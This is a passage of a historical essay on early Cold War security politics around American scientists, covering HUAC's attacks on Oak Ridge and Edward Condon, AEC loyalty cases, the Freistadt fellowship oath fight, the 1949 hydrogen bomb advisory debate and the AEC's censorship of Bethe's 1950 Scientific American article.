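Congress soon added to the pressure. In February 1947 J. Parnell Thomas, the Republican chairman of HUAC, visited Oak Ridge with the committee's investigator, Robert Stripling. Thomas used the visit to start a magazine campaign. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), follows the campaign in detail. His first article, in *American* magazine, claimed that anyone, including the Russians, could now get from the Patent Office most of the atomic patents the Army had held back during the war. The second,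 for *Liberty*, described the production plants, especially Oak Ridge's Clinton Laboratories, as "heavily infested" with "Communist suspects." Thomas wanted Congress to return the whole program to the Army, and six bills to do that were already pending. He also published attacks on Condon's loyalty that year.

Lilienthal was especially worried about how Thomas had seen the files of employees whom the AEC was having trouble clearing. He told his staff to find out, but the official in charge of Oak Ridge never had time to trace all the details. After that, members of Congress needed Washington's approval to enter AEC sites and could not bring anyone with them.

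Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, sent two investigators to check Thomas's story. They found run-down buildings and too few guards, but not the glaring failures he had described. They also concluded that the laboratories should dismiss about 15 employees for security reasons. Their report cleared the AEC of gross neglect but added to the pressure to remove individual scientists.

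On July 9, the New York *Sun* reported that secret bomb data had been stolen from Oak Ridge, though nobody had taken anything important there. But in March 1946, when the Army still ran Los Alamos, two sergeants had taken classified weapon documents from the laboratory as souvenirs. The FBI had recovered the documents and did not suspect espionage. Hickenlooper had to reveal the Los Alamos incident to deny the Oak Ridge story, so by the next day unfriendly newspapers were reporting two thefts.

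The AEC's leaders did try to protect employees. Lilienthal thought refusing a physicist clearance was like giving him a police record, and he disliked having "to play God" with reports from unnamed sources. He asked two lawyers, Archibald Alexander and Robert Finley, to examine the agency's handling of 67 cases involving derogatory information. They concluded that the staff had done "substantial justice." They expected about 250 such cases among 74,000 clearances in 1947, or roughly one in 300. They recommended written standards, an appeal, and a chance for applicants to answer the allegations, but warned that a right to a hearing might go well beyond normal government practice and could expose the FBI's informants.

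Even a careful procedure could be hard on the person waiting for a decision. In June 1947 the commissioners were considering the case of an employee at Brookhaven, the new laboratory on Long Island, who had already been suspended for four months.

### The charges at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven

In the spring of 1948 a loyalty board began hearing cases at Oak Ridge. The Gisborne Herald's *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Atom Plant* (1948) reported that officials had suspended two scientists and called up three more, and that about 30 further cases might follow. The local scientists' association printed the charges in its bulletin, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted them that July. The accused could do little about the anonymous sources behind the charges, but publication let other scientists read the allegations.

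One scientist faced a charge that came from his former landlord, who reported finding a copy of *New Masses*, a Communist magazine, in the scientist's room after he had moved out. Someone had also reported that a close relative of his by marriage was a Communist. The letter calling him to the hearing set out each charge, and he could conduct his defense more or less as he liked. But none of the accusations was made under oath, and he could not learn who had supplied the information.

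These charges are hard to answer because they may well be true. The man could explain why he had the magazine, but he could not show that he had never owned it. He also had no control over his relatives, whether the report meant his wife's family or others. Neither charge concerned his handling of secrets. An official could fairly reply that the AEC had to judge risk before any secret went missing, and that the Canadian case had already exposed one Allied physicist as a Soviet source. But a single magazine is very weak evidence of a tie, and the *Herald* reported that even the men hearing the cases admitted most of the accusations were thin.

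Officials may have pursued weak cases partly because Congress was watching. From April 1948, the AEC gave its personnel security files to the Joint Committee, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Ten*. Anyone who dismissed a charge at Oak Ridge that May had to consider how a hostile senator would view the decision.

A case from the same year shows how a hearing could go beyond the charges. Robert Vought, a physicist, had taken part in a seminar series in 1945 with his dissertation adviser, William Stephens. The AEC did not include the seminars in its charges, but Wang found they took up a significant part of the hearing. Vought defended himself in part by appealing to his Americanness. In February 1949 the AEC's director of security wrote that employing him on classified work "would not have endangered the common defense and security."

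By then, Vought had accepted a job outside the AEC's control. The letter cleared his name but did not get him the position he had sought. Wang notes that a few years later Vought would not have had a hearing, because officials would have considered his case moot once he took the new job.

Frank Graham, the president of the University of North Carolina, needed clearance for work at the Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies. The AEC's security office advised against it because he had belonged to groups it considered Communist fronts. The Harvard Crimson's *Standards for Security* reported that most of these groups fought racial discrimination in the South and supported academic freedom. The commissioners overruled the security office, and columnists accused them of laxity. The decision showed that membership in such groups did not have to disqualify someone. But Graham was nationally known,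 and a junior chemist could not expect the commissioners to take the same political risk for him.

The Brookhaven laboratory invited the physicists John and Hildred Blewett to join its staff in 1946. Both had done secret work during the war, but their research at Brookhaven would be unclassified. They needed clearance anyway, and FBI agents questioned them at length about their politics and associations. A review of Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) quotes what Lilienthal wrote in his diary when he heard about them. He complained that investigators were solemnly reporting as derogatory information that a scientist believed in collective bargaining or "the international control of atomic energy," or had once given money to defend the Scottsboro boys, the Black teenagers whom Alabama courts had condemned on false rape charges.

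International control was the Federation's central aim, and it had been official American policy in 1946, when the United States proposed a plan for it at the United Nations. No loyalty rule prohibited supporting it, yet the AEC's chairman was seeing that support in files as a mark against people. He did not say how much it counted against them, and the Blewetts both went on to work on Brookhaven's particle accelerators. Still, a young physicist who knew that investigators recorded such opinions had a reason to keep quiet about them.

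### The fellowship dispute

In May 1949 politicians discovered that Hans Freistadt, a part-time instructor at the University of North Carolina and an open member of the Communist Party, held an AEC fellowship for non-secret research. The National Research Council, which selected the fellows, had chosen him on academic merit, as its rules required. The Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949) says that several other fellows had once shown some interest in the Party, but that none of them was still a Communist or a sympathizer.

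Lilienthal at first defended the award, pointing out that it involved no security risk. He had little or no immediate support from scientists, and he gave way. All AEC fellows, including those doing open research, now had to take a loyalty oath and sign a statement that they were not Communists. Freistadt lost his fellowship and his university post. The Council had reportedly said it was bound to him by contract and would find another way to pay him, but it later refused to support him in any form.

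The Federation opposed the new requirement on May 31, calling oaths, affidavits and clearance investigations in non-secret fields unnecessary and possibly dangerous to science. The statement came late, since the Council had voted a week earlier to oppose further restrictions "beyond oaths and affidavits" and so had already accepted those two.

Senator Joseph O'Mahoney then proposed an amendment to the AEC's funding bill requiring FBI investigations of fellows. The Attorney General could bar anyone he found reasonable grounds to believe disloyal. The test closely followed the one in Truman's 1947 order for federal employees, but the amendment left out the order's protections. Graduate students who handled no secrets would therefore have fewer rights than federal employees, some of whom did handle them. A student would have no hearing and might never learn that anyone had doubted his loyalty.

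Some senators supported the amendment because they wrongly thought the students could see atomic secrets, when any fellow who needed secret information already had to pass an FBI investigation. Others expected fellows to end up in secret work and thought it cheaper to screen them before paying for their training. The Federation answered that the Atomic Energy Act also directed the AEC to support private research. The largest group thought the government should not educate people of doubtful loyalty. This argument did not depend on confusion about secrecy and was harder to answer with technical facts.

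Lee DuBridge, a physicist who advised the AEC, argued that the country trained students because it needed scientists, not as a favor to them. He warned that political investigations would spread "the basic ideas of a police state." Fermi made the more practical objection that checks would find very few doubtful candidates while damaging the morale of all the others.

On July 19 representatives of 15 national organizations, including the Federation, asked O'Mahoney to withdraw his amendment. They sent copies of the request to the other 95 senators and warned that Congress could extend the same principle to all federal support for science and education. The Federation also asked scientists to telegraph their senators. It told them in its newsletter that the amendment would almost certainly pass, and Congress did enact it.

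The Federation's members could all sign a letter against the amendment, but they disagreed about why it was wrong, and not all of them would have defended Freistadt. Some thought the government should not ask about a fellow's politics at all. Others strongly opposed spending public money on "subversives or near-subversives" but did not want the expense or the political policing needed to find them. Others objected mainly to the lack of a hearing.

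### Quiet help or open opposition

By the time of the fellowship dispute, the Federation was also working less publicly. In the autumn of 1948 it set up a Scientists' Committee on Loyalty Problems, with offices in Princeton. Physics Today's *Loyalty* (1948) lists the committee's two purposes as advising scientists under investigation and clarifying the issues behind clearance problems. A scientist facing a board needed to know how to answer the charges and find witnesses. A national campaign might take years, and the publicity could keep him from getting his next job even if the board cleared him.

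The Federation also wanted fairer procedures. Many scientists had lost their clearances without learning why, so it sent scientists around the country a questionnaire about their clearance troubles. The questionnaire worried officials because it asked how much classified work each person did, and the answers might have revealed who was working on what. According to the Federation's account, the government eventually accepted many of its recommendations. The Federation does not deserve all the credit, since Alexander and Finley had asked for written standards and appeals in 1947.

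Wang criticizes how the movement changed. In *Physics World*'s summary of her argument, scientists gave up the public campaigning that had won them civilian control and negotiated in private for limited goals. This eased some of the pressure at first, but in the long run they lost any real influence over science and security policy. She also observes that most of the accused defended themselves by insisting they were loyal, which tacitly accepted the government's right to ask. Vought's appeal to his Americanness fits that pattern, since it helped him but left the next applicant facing the same questions.

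The timing of the fellowship dispute supports her. Lilienthal had taken a public stand and needed scientists' support within days. By the time the Federation issued its statement, he and the Research Council had already conceded the oath, and there was much less left to defend.

The Federation still fought O'Mahoney's amendment in public, and in March 1950 the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1950) attacked loyalty provisions that the House had added to the bill for a National Science Foundation. Open opposition also had a worse record by then. In 1946 the scientists had an ally running the Senate committee and a public eager to hear about the bomb, but in 1949 an overwhelming majority of senators wanted FBI checks and the scientists' own organization was shrinking. The Federation's loss of influence after 1946 may owe more to these changes than to its choice of methods.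 A louder campaign might have failed sooner, and some of the people the Federation was advising might have lost their clearance cases as a result.

Private argument had some chance of success with the AEC of 1947 to 1949. Lilienthal disliked the evidence he was receiving, his lawyers favored appeals, and the commissioners were willing to overrule their security office. But that chance depended on these men staying in office and on Congress leaving them some discretion.

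A fair hearing could also do little for Freistadt, who had already said publicly that he was a Communist. It can help someone accused because a landlord found a magazine, since the board may decide that the magazine proves nothing. Freistadt needed scientists to argue that a student's politics should not matter in open research, and the Federation's members were divided on that.

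## Edward Condon and the House Un-American Activities Committee

Edward Condon was more prominent than the scientists accused at Oak Ridge, who were little known outside their laboratories. He had made his name in quantum physics in the 1920s. In 1943 he went to Los Alamos as Oppenheimer's assistant director, but he clashed with Groves over security rules and living conditions and resigned after six weeks. In the fall of 1945 he took over the National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department agency that led the government's research in physics and engineering. That fall he also became scientific adviser to Senator McMahon's committee on atomic energy, where he helped draft the Atomic Energy Act.

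Like other atomic scientists, Condon expected the American atomic monopoly to be short. He later complained, in an interview with the American Institute of Physics (1973), that people treated this prediction as if it were a hope. Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, writes that Condon saw open scientific exchange as the way to avoid atomic war.

J. Parnell Thomas began attacking Condon during the House debate on the atomic energy bill in 1946. Army security officers had revoked Condon's passport the year before, just before he was to leave for a scientific celebration in the Soviet Union. They had made no finding against his loyalty, but Thomas hinted at a darker reason for the revocation. After Thomas's magazine articles of 1947, Condon wrote to offer his testimony at any time and, by his own account, got no reply.

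### The report of March 1, 1948

Thomas, by then chairman of HUAC, was in a hospital bed when he released the committee's report on Condon. It called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security" and said the Secretary of Commerce should either dismiss him or explain why not. Condon first heard of the report when reporters telephoned for comment, before he could get a copy.

The report did not accuse him of breaking any law or giving away any secret. Its evidence was mostly about people he knew and opinions he had expressed. Three professors examined it for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and World History Commons' *AAAS Defends Edward Condon from HUAC, 1948* reprints their statement. They and Wang supply the facts that HUAC left out:

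| HUAC's evidence | What HUAC left out |
|---|---|
| His AEC clearance was still "pending" | The AEC had a routine backlog |
| He had been in contact with an alleged spy | The FBI had no evidence linking the contacts to spying |
| He associated with diplomats from Poland and other Eastern European countries | The diplomat it discussed most was a physicist and a member of the UN Atomic Energy Commission |
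| He belonged to the American-Soviet Science Society | The Rockefeller Foundation sponsored the society, which made Soviet research available to Americans |
| He made friendly speeches about Russian scientists | He made them soon after the war, when American scientists generally wanted to resume contact |

The most serious item was Condon's contact with an alleged spy. In May 1947 Averell Harriman, the Secretary of Commerce, had asked the FBI for everything it had on Condon. Hoover's confidential reply summarized uncorroborated reports from informants. HUAC obtained parts of the reply and quoted a sentence saying that Condon had been in contact, as late as 1947, with a man whom a confessed Soviet agent accused of espionage. In the next sentence, Hoover wrote that there was no evidence that these contacts were related to the man's espionage. HUAC omitted that sentence, which the Commerce Department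 apparently leaked to the press.

HUAC had a reasonable question to ask, because Condon ran a government laboratory that did military work, and the FBI's failure to find a link did not prove that there was none. But he had already offered to answer questions, and the committee published the suspicion without calling him.

Wang finds several political motives. Thomas had opposed civilian control of atomic energy and regarded scientific exchange with the Soviet Union as little better than spying. HUAC was a weak committee that most members of Congress looked down on, and it was about to request a record $200,000, double its previous year's budget, which the House approved overwhelmingly. It was also an election year, and Republicans wanted to show that Truman was careless about Communists. Condon's supporters feared a new attempt to undo the Atomic Energy Act, but Wang thinks HUAC lacked the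 power to challenge the Joint Committee, which closely guarded its authority over the subject. These motives explain the timing better than the evidence does, since Hoover had written his letter the previous May.

### The fight over Condon's file

HUAC demanded the full text of the letter. It had also tried and failed to get the papers of the Commerce Department's loyalty board, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *PAPERS TO BE WITHHELD* (1948). Truman (1948) responded with a directive, dated March 13 and released two days later, that closed all loyalty files to anyone outside the executive branch. Officials who received a subpoena were to decline it "respectfully" and send it to the White House. Truman said he was protecting the FBI's sources and preventing the spread of unfounded allegations against employees. The White House cited precedents going back to George Washington.

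Harriman then refused to hand over Condon's records. On April 22 the House passed Resolution 522, which ordered Truman to release the file. He refused again and had every copy of the letter moved to the White House. The chairman of the Republican National Committee listed impeachment among the steps Congress might take. But the Senate never voted on the resolution, so Truman had no legal duty to obey it, and by June the immediate controversy had died down.

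Congress could hardly judge whether the loyalty program worked without seeing any of the files, but Truman had reason to withhold them because HUAC had just misquoted a letter from one. The secrecy also hurt Condon, because it let Thomas blame Truman for the committee's failure to hold a hearing and let columnists ask what the President was hiding. On May 5 Condon asked the Commerce Department to release the letter. Truman's policy may have protected federal employees as a group, but it kept Condon from publishing the letter himself.

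Some people could still see the files. Condon said that during the dispute, Senator McMahon asked a friend in the FBI for Condon's file, and a messenger brought it to the senator's office. Condon heard this from James Newman, the lawyer on McMahon's committee, who read the file with McMahon. One entry described Condon as a close associate of Newman, who had supposedly passed secret data to the Russians during the war.

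According to Condon, Newman had worked on a plan to estimate German production from the serial numbers on captured equipment, and the Allies needed the Russians to supply the numbers. Harriman, then ambassador in Moscow, was supposed to ask for them. An investigator who read only the entry would have counted it against both Newman and Condon.

Truman kept to the policy. When a subcommittee wanted State Department files for its inquiry into Joseph McCarthy's charges, he cited the 1948 directive in a letter to a senator (Truman Library, 1950).

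### Six years of reviews

Condon requested his first loyalty hearing himself. Worried by Thomas's articles, he persuaded Harriman in late 1947 or early 1948 to hold it. Harriman thought him unduly nervous, and the hearing was perfunctory. When HUAC's report appeared, the Commerce Department announced that its board had cleared him on February 24. Condon said in 1973 that the board had not reached a decision by then, and that it wrote one after the attack and backdated it. His dates are often unreliable, but he had no obvious reason to invent a story that weakened his own clearance.

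The AEC's review was more thorough. Time reported that its five commissioners, three of them Republicans, examined two FBI investigations that summer. They cleared Condon and said they had "no question whatever" about his loyalty. By his account, the Commerce Department then decided that its own hearing had been too superficial and held another in the fall, with new charges. Someone there asked him to respond to the claim that he was highly critical of older ideas in physics. He affirmed his belief in Archimedes and Newton, and the board cleared him.

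In April 1951 Richard Vail, a Republican member of HUAC, revived the 1948 charges. The Commerce Department was also reevaluating Condon under Truman's stricter standard, which required no new evidence. Condon left the Bureau that summer to direct research at Corning Glass Works. Wang attributes his departure partly to frustration at the prospect of another fight. Condon emphasized that Corning paid three times as much and that his two sons were about to start college, so loyalty pressure was probably only one reason. Time's *Science* describes a farewell dinner for 400 scientists and officials, where he dropped his prepared talk on basic research and attacked HUAC for never holding public hearings on his case.

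HUAC finally heard Condon on September 5, 1952, in Chicago. Vail had promised "additional and shocking material", but the committee spent most of six hours on its old allegations and produced no evidence of wrongdoing. Condon recalled that two of the three congressmen present were running for office in Chicago districts. Vail's campaign literature listed the investigation among his main achievements. The committee offered Condon the chance to add a written statement, then printed the transcript before his lawyer had sent the statement in.

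The next case arose from Corning's work for the Navy. Condon received charges in late 1953, under the new industrial security procedure, and had a two-day hearing the following spring before a board of military officers and a civilian. Officials again asked why he had let a civil rights group, the Southern Conference for Human Welfare, list him as a sponsor of a dinner about seven years earlier. Condon wanted the printed program to show how many respectable people had also sponsored the dinner. His lawyers had a copy, which came from the files of his chief lawyer, Henry Fowler. Fowler had once led the group in Virginia and did not want even Condon to know.

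The board cleared Condon in June 1954. In October the Washington Post reported the clearance, although Condon had begged the paper not to. Within days the Secretary of the Navy suspended the clearance, and Vice President Nixon, who was campaigning in Montana, claimed credit. Neither man pointed to new evidence. When Fowler asked what would happen next, the Defense Department's counsel proposed a new hearing before a new board. Condon, who had passed four reviews, first said he would welcome another. But in December he refused to face "a potentially indefinite series of reviews and re-reviews" and withdrew his application.

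Under these rules, a clearance settled very little. Each agency decided only whether to employ Condon or show him its own secrets, and its decision did not bind the next agency. Officials could reopen a case under a tougher standard without any new facts. HUAC was not a court and did not have to reach a verdict, so it could never acquit him. Each review also left a record of the charges for the next official to read.

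A rule that allowed security officials to reopen a clearance case only on new evidence would have blocked the suspension of October 1954. Officials could reasonably object to making clearances permanent, because a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and a person who was trustworthy in 1948 might not be in 1954. They also have to be able to act if a former colleague confesses to spying, and the rule would still have let them do that.

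Losing his clearance made it harder for Condon to get even jobs that involved no secrets. New York University withdrew an offer to make him chairman of its physics department in 1955, after a trustee heard that the university would lose federal money if it hired him. The University of Pennsylvania could not give him a permanent post either, because a trustee who was a senior Navy official objected. Washington University in St. Louis hired him in 1956. About ten years later, after he had moved to Colorado, a colleague asked him to apply for clearance again, and he got it without difficulty.

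### What the scientific societies did

Scientists defended Condon quickly and in large numbers. The American Physical Society issued a statement on March 5, 1948, four days after HUAC's report. The Federation of American Scientists asked its members to write to Congress and the Commerce Department. On April 12 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, Einstein's group, held a dinner for Condon. About 150 scientists endorsed the dinner, including nine Nobel Prize winners.

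Condon's defenders made different arguments. In World History Commons' *National Academy of Sciences objects to political persecution of Condon, 1948*, a statement by Academy members condemned HUAC for presenting a man as guilty before he could answer, but declined to judge the accusations. It warned that such attacks would keep good scientists out of government, but also promised that scientists would serve in any national emergency "at whatever personal cost", so Congress had little reason to fear offending them.

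More people could sign a complaint about procedure because they did not have to vouch for Condon, but it left open whether he was loyal. The Academy had also circulated the draft with HUAC's full report attached but no reply from Condon. Eight scientists, including the physicist I. I. Rabi, objected and sent Academy members the American Academy's statement, which said that HUAC had no valid evidence of disloyalty.

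The effect of the defense is hard to separate from that of other causes. The Commerce Department supported Condon before the societies had time to act, and the AEC relied on FBI investigations. The clearest result came on September 13, at the centennial meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, when Truman shook Condon's hand on stage and told the audience that smears against scientists were "the most un-American thing we have to contend with today." The association's president had wanted Truman to speak, and Condon and his assistant had written the first draft of the speech. Truman was about to begin his campaign tour, and a large, friendly audience of scientists made it easier for him to stand by Condon.

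HUAC kept postponing its 1948 hearing and eventually dropped it. Condon thought this was partly because the committee had found a better target in Alger Hiss, a former State Department official accused of spying. The societies probably helped him keep his job in 1948, but they could not stop HUAC or the Navy from using the same charges later.

### Help for less famous scientists

When HUAC called younger physicists to Washington, Condon put them up at his house on the Bureau's grounds and advised them about lawyers. No scientific society was publicly helping them. His guests included Bernard Peters, David Bohm and other former students of Oppenheimer. The American Institute of Physics' *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025) reports that an FBI wiretap recorded Condon inviting Peters in 1948.

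His guests Bohm and Rossi Lomanitz were indicted for contempt of Congress and acquitted, but Bohm lost his post at Princeton and left for Brazil. Lomanitz lost his post at Fisk University and worked as a day laborer, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *HUAC and the Manhattan Project* (2016). He and his wife lived outside Oklahoma City in a one-room shack made of airplane engine crates.

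Fame explains only part of the difference. The museum says Bohm and Lomanitz had joined the Communist Party at Berkeley, and HUAC questioned them while looking for a suspected spy among their friends. Condon had taken little part in politics before the war and could answer every question without admitting Party membership or naming old comrades. The societies could defend him without deciding whether a Communist should keep a university job, a question that had divided scientists in the Freistadt dispute.

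Condon also had money and connections. The Washington law firm of Arnold, Fortas and Porter helped him for free during the early attacks, and Corning paid $10,000 for a lawyer at the one-day Chicago hearing. In 1954 Fowler had him ask about 20 prominent people for letters of support. Oppenheimer was one of them, but their lawyers agreed that neither man should vouch for the other because both were under investigation. Oppenheimer nonetheless testified at his own hearing that he was prepared to support Condon. The findings against Oppenheimer, quoted in Time's *THE ATOM*, cited this as putting friends ahead of security.

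## Secrecy and the hydrogen bomb debate of 1949 and 1950

In the autumn of 1949, scientists with the highest clearances argued over a weapon that few Americans had heard of. A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. Edward Teller had worked on the idea at Los Alamos during the war. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows how often other leading physicists changed their minds about it. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it during the war and opposed it after Hiroshima, but by 1947 Fermi was urging work on it again. Little work followed. By Teller's later count, three senior physicists spent a combined total of about eleven months on the project between 1947 and 1949.

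### The Soviet test and the case for the Super

In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, held the month before. Los Alamos had not expected a Soviet test before 1952.

Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, proposed on October 5 that the country commit as much talent and money to the Super as it had to the first atomic bomb. Five days later, the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator McMahon that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They reasoned that the Soviet Union would struggle to match the American stock of atomic bombs and so had a strong incentive to build a Super first. It also had Pyotr Kapitza, a leading expert on the light elements. They were guessing at Soviet motives and had no evidence of a Soviet program. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos,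 admitted that Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet efforts. He concluded that the laboratory should work as fast as its resources allowed.

Teller had answered the moral objection in 1945. He wrote that if a Super was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years, and that refusing to study it would not avoid its consequences. By October 1949 he was warning that if the Soviets demonstrated one first, the American position would be "hopeless". Arthur Compton, the former head of the Chicago laboratory, had written in 1945 that he would prefer defeat to a victory won with such a weapon, but within about three years he wanted the United States to have it first.

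### The advisers' report of October 30

Oppenheimer chaired a meeting of the General Advisory Committee, the AEC's panel of outside scientific advisers, from October 28 to 30. Eight of its nine members attended. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, described the technical obstacles to building a hydrogen bomb. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the bomb's main value would be "psychological".

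The General Advisory Committee (1949) favored a stronger atomic arsenal. It asked the AEC to study ways of producing more bomb material and to put more effort into tactical atomic weapons. But no member would endorse a high-priority program to build the Super.

Many of the reasons were technical. Deuterium was so hard to ignite that the bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. Reactors would have to make the tritium, using neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs. The only way to test a design was to build a bomb and explode it. The committee still gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

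If the hydrogen bomb did work, its power would be limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry, because deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more. The advisers expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, which would devastate hundreds of square miles. They knew of no economical way to use a smaller hydrogen bomb. They believed that a weapon of that size could not be used against military targets alone and would kill vast numbers of civilians.

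The members disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex saying that the United States should never produce the bomb. They did not think American work on it would deter the Soviets, and they believed the existing atomic stockpile would allow a comparable reprisal if the Soviets used one. In a minority annex, Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge against it. They thought the United States could probably detect another power's test without inspectors, as it had just done with the Soviet atomic bomb.

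Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories and one of the signers, identified a weakness in the moral argument when he said during the meeting that he saw no moral difference between one bomb and another many times larger. Conant replied that there were grades of morality. But the majority's plan for reprisal meant bombing Soviet cities with atomic weapons, so its moral case rested on how many more people a Super would kill.

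### Truman's order and the design that failed

The AEC usually settled questions about new weapons itself, after consulting the Defense Department. This time the commissioners were split. Strauss pressed for the Super, and Lilienthal opposed it. In November they told Truman, in a report printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not settle the question themselves. A special committee of the National Security Council then advised him.

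On January 31, 1950, Truman (1950) directed the AEC to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the AEC and the Defense Department. Publicly, he said only that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. His letter to Lilienthal also restricted further official information. The advisers had instead asked the government to declassify enough to tell the public how destructive the weapon would be and that it had no known peaceful use.

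When Truman gave the order, nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), Bethe said that there had been no clear technical program to follow, and that new calculations at Los Alamos soon showed the optimism of 1949 to be "very shaky". In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* still left open whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense.

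In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach. The Teller-Ulam design, as it is now called, used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer reversed his position once the new work showed that the bomb could be built, largely because he thought the Soviets would eventually make one too. The new design resolved the technical objection of 1949 but not the moral one, since the bomb would kill as many civilians as before. Oppenheimer's reversal suggests that feasibility and the Soviet threat had mattered a great deal to him all along.

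The Soviets tested their hydrogen bomb in 1955, according to Milestone Documents. The majority of the advisers had doubted that the Soviets would necessarily have one within a decade, so they underestimated how soon it could happen. York still judges in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers were basically correct. The dates cannot settle the matter, because the Soviets were responding to an American program and nobody knows what they would have done if the United States had held back.

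### Public argument without the facts

Scientists helped to keep the debate secret. In the late 1940s the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which often criticized secrecy, refused to print speculation about the hydrogen bomb because it might encourage the Soviets to start work on one. News of the debate leaked before Truman decided, but Szilard wrote that all but one of the scientists stayed silent so as not to embarrass the administration. He thought this might have been a mistake. The Society for Social Responsibility in Science telegraphed Truman to ask for a thorough public discussion before he decided, but it did so on January 31, 1950, the day he announced his decision.

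Four days later, twelve physicists at a meeting in New York, including Bethe, Victor Weisskopf and Frederick Seitz, issued a public appeal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950), they argued that no nation had the right to use such a bomb, "no matter how righteous its cause". They asked the government to declare that it would never use the bomb first, and said the only justification for developing it was to prevent its use. They did not ask Truman to cancel the program.

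Bethe explained the appeal in a radio discussion on February 26, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed. He said that perhaps the only valid reason to build the bomb was to avoid facing a Soviet ultimatum without one, and that if so, the United States would lose nothing by promising not to use it first. Szilard, who was also on the program, said the appeal's sentiment had impressed him more than its logic.

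The Federation asked for a new commission to review atomic policy, but Truman saw no need for one. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said he would not know where to find qualified people who were not already working on the subject for the government. Acheson was probably close to right, and the people already doing that work could not speak freely. Oppenheimer (1950), in *Fateful Decision*, complained that the government had made its choice "on the basis of facts held secret", though those facts could have been of little help to an enemy. He could not tell his listeners that his own committee had opposed the program. The government kept most of the committee's report secret until 1974.

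In March the AEC tightened the rules. *Security Ban Imposed*, a newspaper report from Washington dated March 29, reported that the agency had ordered everyone in the atomic program to say nothing about the hydrogen bomb and had asked former staff to do the same. The ban covered all technical information on thermonuclear weapons and reactions, including unclassified material already in print. The agency feared that statements by its scientists might seem to carry its approval. By May it had withdrawn the order's wording, but Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported that the order itself apparently remained in force.

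### The burning of Scientific American

Bethe had meanwhile written an article for Scientific American's April issue, the second in a series of four on the hydrogen bomb. The Bulletin also printed a version that month, *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950), in which he set out to correct technical misconceptions and discuss the moral and political questions. He had shown a draft to colleagues, and the AEC obtained it. The historian Alfred McCoy describes what followed in Scientific American.

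After the presses had started, the AEC telegraphed the magazine to forbid publication. Gerard Piel, the editor, asked which passages were the problem. Officials answered that any details could compromise national security. After a private confrontation, they agreed to let the article appear with what Piel called "ritual deletions". The printers melted down the offending type, and the 3,000 copies already printed went into an incinerator along with the proofs. Piel's colleague Donald Miller had suggested burning them, remarking that someone could piece shredded copies back together.

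MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish*, which draws on Bethe's FBI file, says four technical paragraphs were cut. It also describes a government raid on the magazine's offices, which does not fit McCoy's account of a negotiation. Piel said the deleted passages included information already in print. The Press' *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) reported that the editors had not considered any of it secret.

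Piel worried that someone at the AEC would leak the affair to HUAC or Joseph McCarthy, so he took the story himself to the New York Times, which ran it on the front page on April 1. The deletions remained, but the publicity made it much harder to accuse the magazine of hiding a security breach.

### Repeating published facts

Officials could defend the ban by arguing that an expert with a clearance can confirm a secret by repeating something already in print. Suppose physics journals had described ten ways to ignite deuterium, nine of which would fail. A journalist who described one of the ten would tell a Soviet physicist nothing new. If Bethe described it, the physicist would have a reason to try it first, because Bethe had seen the secret calculations and had briefed the AEC's advisers only months before.

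Bethe accepted part of this argument. He said on the radio that he had opposed any public discussion before Truman's decision, because such discussion revealed to the Russians that American experts thought the bomb feasible. The twelve physicists called this "the most valuable hint" that Russia had received. The General Advisory Committee had also been careful about secrecy. Its proposed public statement would have named deuterium but did not need to mention how to set the bomb off or the expected role of tritium.

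But the defense applies only when an expert's choice among published ideas shows which one the government believes, and the AEC banned much more than that. Bethe told radio listeners that a bomb a thousand times as powerful would spread its blast ten times as far, and so destroy a hundred times the area. This revealed nothing about the design, and any physicist could do the arithmetic. By the time of the March order, the President had also announced that the country was trying to build the bomb.

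Later in 1950 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) published a staff study that set out the roles of deuterium, tritium and the atomic trigger. If Bethe's deleted paragraphs revealed no more than that, it is hard to see what secret burning the copies protected, since a congressional committee was at least as authoritative as he was. The censorship also risked confirming what it was meant to hide, because anyone who had kept Bethe's draft could compare it with the printed article and see which four paragraphs worried the AEC. Klaus Fuchs had attended the secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946, so Moscow may already have known more about the early design than American newspaper readers did.

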